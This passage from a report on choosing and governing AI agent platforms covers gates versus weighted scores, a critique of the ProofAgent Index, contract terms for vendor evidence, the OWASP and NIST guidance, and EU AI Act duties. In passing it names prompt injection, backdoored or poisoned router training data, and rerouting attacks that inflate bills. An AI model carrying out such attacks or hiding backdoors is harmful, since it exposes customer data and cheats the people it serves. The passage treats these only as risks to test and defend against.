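For the repeated runs, the buyer would freeze the configuration and label each tool by what it can change and whether anyone can undo the change. The results would include the cost per success, with the cost of failed runs counted. If ten runs cost $2 each and eight succeed, each success costs $2.50.

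The framework suggests six gates: correct permissions, complete records, resistance to prompt injection, data location, human approval and minimum reliability. It then ranks only the platforms that pass all six and stay within limits on cost and delay. The score for ranking puts each rating on a scale from 0 to 1:

*score = sum of weight × (rating − 1) ÷ 9, over all capabilities*

### A higher average and a failed gate

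Suppose the shop is choosing between two platforms for its refund assistant. It rates each platform on four capabilities and sets one gate, which a platform fails if any of 300 attempts from an ordinary customer's account reveals another customer's data.

| | Weight | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund decisions | 40% | 9 | 8 |
| Recovery from faults | 30% | 8 | 7 |
| Clear records | 20% | 8 | 8 |
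| Ease of use | 10% | 9 | 6 |
| Score | | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Attempts that revealed another customer's data | Gate | 3 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

Platform A has the higher score but fails the gate, so the shop chooses B.

Without a gate, the shop would have to include data access in the average. Suppose it gives data access 10% of the total weight, shrinks the other weights in proportion, and gives A the lowest possible rating and B the highest. Both platforms then score 0.75. A wins if the weight is 9%, and B wins if it is 11%. Whether the shop chose a platform that exposes customers' addresses would depend on a difference of two percentage points that nobody could justify. A would do even better if its rating were the share of attempts it blocked, which was 99%.

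The shop doesn't have to reject A permanently. If all three leaks came through document search, the shop could switch that function off and test the restricted version. The vendor could also fix the fault, but the shop would then have to retest with new attempts, because the vendor might have fixed only the three cases it was shown.

### Gates or weights?

Ali and colleagues argue that no capability score should make up for a failed permission control. Their argument is most convincing when the failure could cause harm that the company can't undo. Requiring a pass also makes it harder for a buyer who likes a product to excuse a serious fault.

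Weighted scores work well for qualities that vary by degree. A company may reasonably accept slightly worse answers at half the price. A pass/fail gate ignores how far a platform is from the threshold, and with enough gates no platform would pass.

Gates don't remove arbitrary choices either. If a platform has to complete 95% of 300 honest tasks, it passes with 285 and fails with 284. A platform whose true completion rate is exactly 95% would fail more than 40% of the time by chance. The chance of wrongly failing a good platform also grows with the number of gates. If each of six gates wrongly fails a good platform 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, the platform has a 26% chance of failing at least one.

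A gate that allows no failures is much easier to pass when the test is small. A platform that leaks data once in 1,000 attempts has a 74% chance of passing a test of 300 attempts. The company therefore has to specify the number and kind of attempts along with the failure limit, or a vendor can improve its chances by running fewer attempts.

Money can make some of the weights less arbitrary. Ali and colleagues propose calculating the net value of each use from a pilot:

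*net value = staff time saved + errors avoided + extra revenue − computing − tools − oversight − expected losses*

Suppose a shop runs a pilot that handles 1,000 refund claims. The pilot saves $3,000 of staff time, but models and tools cost $400 and reviews take $600 of staff time. If ten claims end in a wrongful refund of $100, the shop gains $1,000; with twenty, it breaks even. Because these errors are measured in dollars, the shop can trade accuracy against cost without inventing a weight for either. A leaked home address has no agreed price, so a gate suits that risk better.

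The company should choose the gates and weights before it sees the results. It can then recalculate the scores with other plausible weights. If the winner changes, the platforms are effectively tied, and the company might choose the one that is easier to leave.

### Release, restriction and withdrawal

A platform that passes its gates can start with a small group of users and a low limit on what it may do. Later decisions depend on the kind of failure:

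| Result | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|
| Every gate passed, and the pilot's net value is positive | Release for the tested uses and extend gradually |
| A gate failed through one tool or model | Remove that tool or model, then repeat the test |
| A gate failed and the company can't isolate the cause | Don't release, or withdraw if already in use |
| Every gate passed, but reviews cost more than the time saved | Keep to simpler tasks, or stop the pilot |
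| The vendor changed a model and the company has not retested | Return to the tested set of models, or require approval for consequential actions |

Retesting after every version change could be expensive when the pool of models changes as often as Microsoft's. A company could run the gate tests each time and repeat the full comparison less often. It also needs a named person with authority to switch the platform off, and a way to continue the work while the platform is off.

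### Capability, red-team reports and readiness

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from whether an organisation is ready to release it. A capability score measures how well the agent performs in a test, and a red-team report describes unsafe behaviour that people found by attacking it. Readiness also depends on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, who approved the agent, who monitors it and how the organisation would return to an earlier version. The refund assistant could score 95% and pass a red-team test, but the shop would not be ready to release the assistant if nobody could stop wrongful payments on a Sunday.

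Bousetouane's ProofAgent Index combines four scores from 0 to 100: observed behaviour (E), the quality of the agent's instructions and controls (Q), compliance evidence (C) and governance (G). With equal weights, it is their geometric mean:

*index = (E × Q × C × G)^(1/4)*

An agent needs an index of 65 to be "ready with caveats" and 85 to be "ready". Some failures, such as a critical safety failure or missing mandatory evidence, trigger a hard block that caps the index at 64. The index is a geometric mean, which penalises a low score more than an ordinary average does but still lets high scores partly offset it. An agent with 20 for behaviour and 100 for everything else would score 67, enough for "ready with caveats" unless a hard block applied.

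Bousetouane tested the index on 12 agents. The agents covered healthcare and finance, used three Llama models of different strengths, and had either weak or thorough instructions and controls. Bousetouane calculated each agent's index from 25 turns of conversation designed to cause failures. Each agent then faced 10 different turns, which decided whether it passed, and eight agents failed.

The paper reports an AUC of 0.98 for the index and 0.80 for the behaviour score alone, and this difference is its main evidence that the other three scores help. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing agent scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. But in the paper's own table of results, every passing agent scored at least 96 for behaviour and no failing agent scored above 52.04, so the behaviour score alone separated them perfectly and its AUC is 1.0, not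 0.80. The hard block can't have improved the result either, because every blocked agent already scored below 64.

The index also rated two of the eight failing agents "ready with caveats". One was a healthcare agent that used the weakest model. It scored 52 for behaviour but above 90 on the other three measures, so its index was 80, the same as that of a finance agent that passed.

The test could not have shown much benefit from governance, because the final exam measured only behaviour. For example, a plan for returning to an earlier version doesn't help an agent answer a trick question. A better test would follow agents after release and record how often incidents happened and how quickly staff stopped them. None of the agents used a router or several models. Bousetouane also works for the company that makes the software that calculated the index and graded the exam.

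A larger test, of 10,000 turns, gives better evidence than the index that capability and readiness differ. The strongest model failed on 49% of turns when it had weak instructions and controls. With thorough instructions and controls, the middle model failed on 0.5% of turns, but the weakest still failed on 52%. A model's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to the safety of a platform built on it, although good controls can't make up for a model that is too weak. A company can use the four headings as a checklist without averaging them.

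### Evidence that only the vendor holds

A customer can use its own tasks to test refund decisions, permissions and resistance to attacks, and to measure delays and costs. It can also record which model the platform names in each response. Ali and colleagues recommend that buyers run the demonstrations themselves and ask for logs and test reports instead of verbal assurances.

Some evidence has to come from the vendor. These contract terms would help a customer get it:

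| What the vendor knows | Why the customer needs it | Contract term |
|---|---|---|
| How it trained and tested the router | Training data define a "good" choice and may contain a backdoor | Data sources, checks for poisoning, and results for each type of request |
| Past incidents | A short test can miss a rare routing fault | A history of breaches, outages and misrouting, and a deadline for reporting new ones |
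| Planned changes to models, routers and filters | Earlier test results may stop applying | Notice of, say, 30 days, and the right to keep the tested set during that time |
| Where requests go | Data may reach an unapproved company or country | A list of subcontractors and locations, with notice of changes |
| Known weaknesses | The customer can test them or avoid the affected uses | A written list, updated with each version |

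The contract should also allow security testing, including attacks, on a separate copy of the platform. For every request, the customer needs a log it can export, with:

- the time, the caller and the application
- the router's version, settings and permitted models
- the model requested, the model and version that answered, and any failover
- guardrail decisions, tool calls, human approvals and resulting changes to records

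A separate log should record who changed the platform's settings. To protect privacy, the company might keep full conversations only for consequential actions and delete them after a fixed period.

A contract can't make a vendor disclose information it doesn't have. Anthropic, for example, learned of its 2025 misrouting from users' complaints. If a vendor refuses to disclose a router's training data, an independent auditor could inspect it under a confidentiality agreement. If the vendor refuses that too, the customer can leave the router off and use the gateway with a named model.

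### Voluntary guidance

OWASP, a non-profit organisation, publishes lists of common security risks. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a new top ten for language-model applications. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency". The list also includes supply chains, poisoned data and unbounded consumption. A malicious gateway package would fit under supply chains, and a rerouting attack that increases the bill would fit under unbounded consumption. None of the ten categories is specific to a router's choice of model.

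The OWASP GenAI Security Project published a separate list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, in December 2025. According to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the list's categories include supply chains and insecure communication between agents. A company can use both lists to look for gaps in its tests, but covering every category would not show that a platform is safe.

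The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and a profile for generative AI in 2024. The framework recommends that organisations map, measure, manage and govern risks throughout a system's life. On a platform with several models, that would mean covering every model and supplier, and measuring the risks again when a model or supplier changes.

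### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act legally distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or market it under their own name, from deployers, which use one. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), the European Commission's November guidelines on transparency define a deployer by its responsibility for deciding whether and how to use a system. A company can therefore be a deployer even if the vendor runs the whole platform.

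Some duties already apply to ordinary systems such as a refund assistant. Since August 2, 2026, providers have had to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* adds that a deployer must tell callers if it analyses their mood to route their calls. Providers and deployers must also help their staff understand AI, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, says they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

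The stricter duties cover high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists sorting job applications and some credit scoring as examples. The July amendments postponed the duties for these uses to December 2, 2027, and for AI in certain regulated products to August 2, 2028. The refund assistant would probably not be high-risk, but the platform could be if the company also used it to sort job applications.

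According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor its operation. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. Article 26 doesn't prescribe a test of the router or a maximum attack success rate.

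Deployers must keep automatic logs for at least six months, but only the logs they control. The vendor of a hosted router may control the record of which model answered, so the deployer may need a contract term to get that record.

A deployer also takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, confirm that the last case includes general-purpose systems. A company that adapted a customer-service platform to rank job applicants could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system.

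The original provider would then have to supply technical documentation, describe known failure modes and give access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the provider clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one, so a buyer should look for such a restriction before signing. The provider of a high-risk system also needs written agreements with suppliers of its models, tools and services. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, so a company that builds a high-risk system on an open-source gateway may have to produce the evidence that a supplier would otherwise provide.
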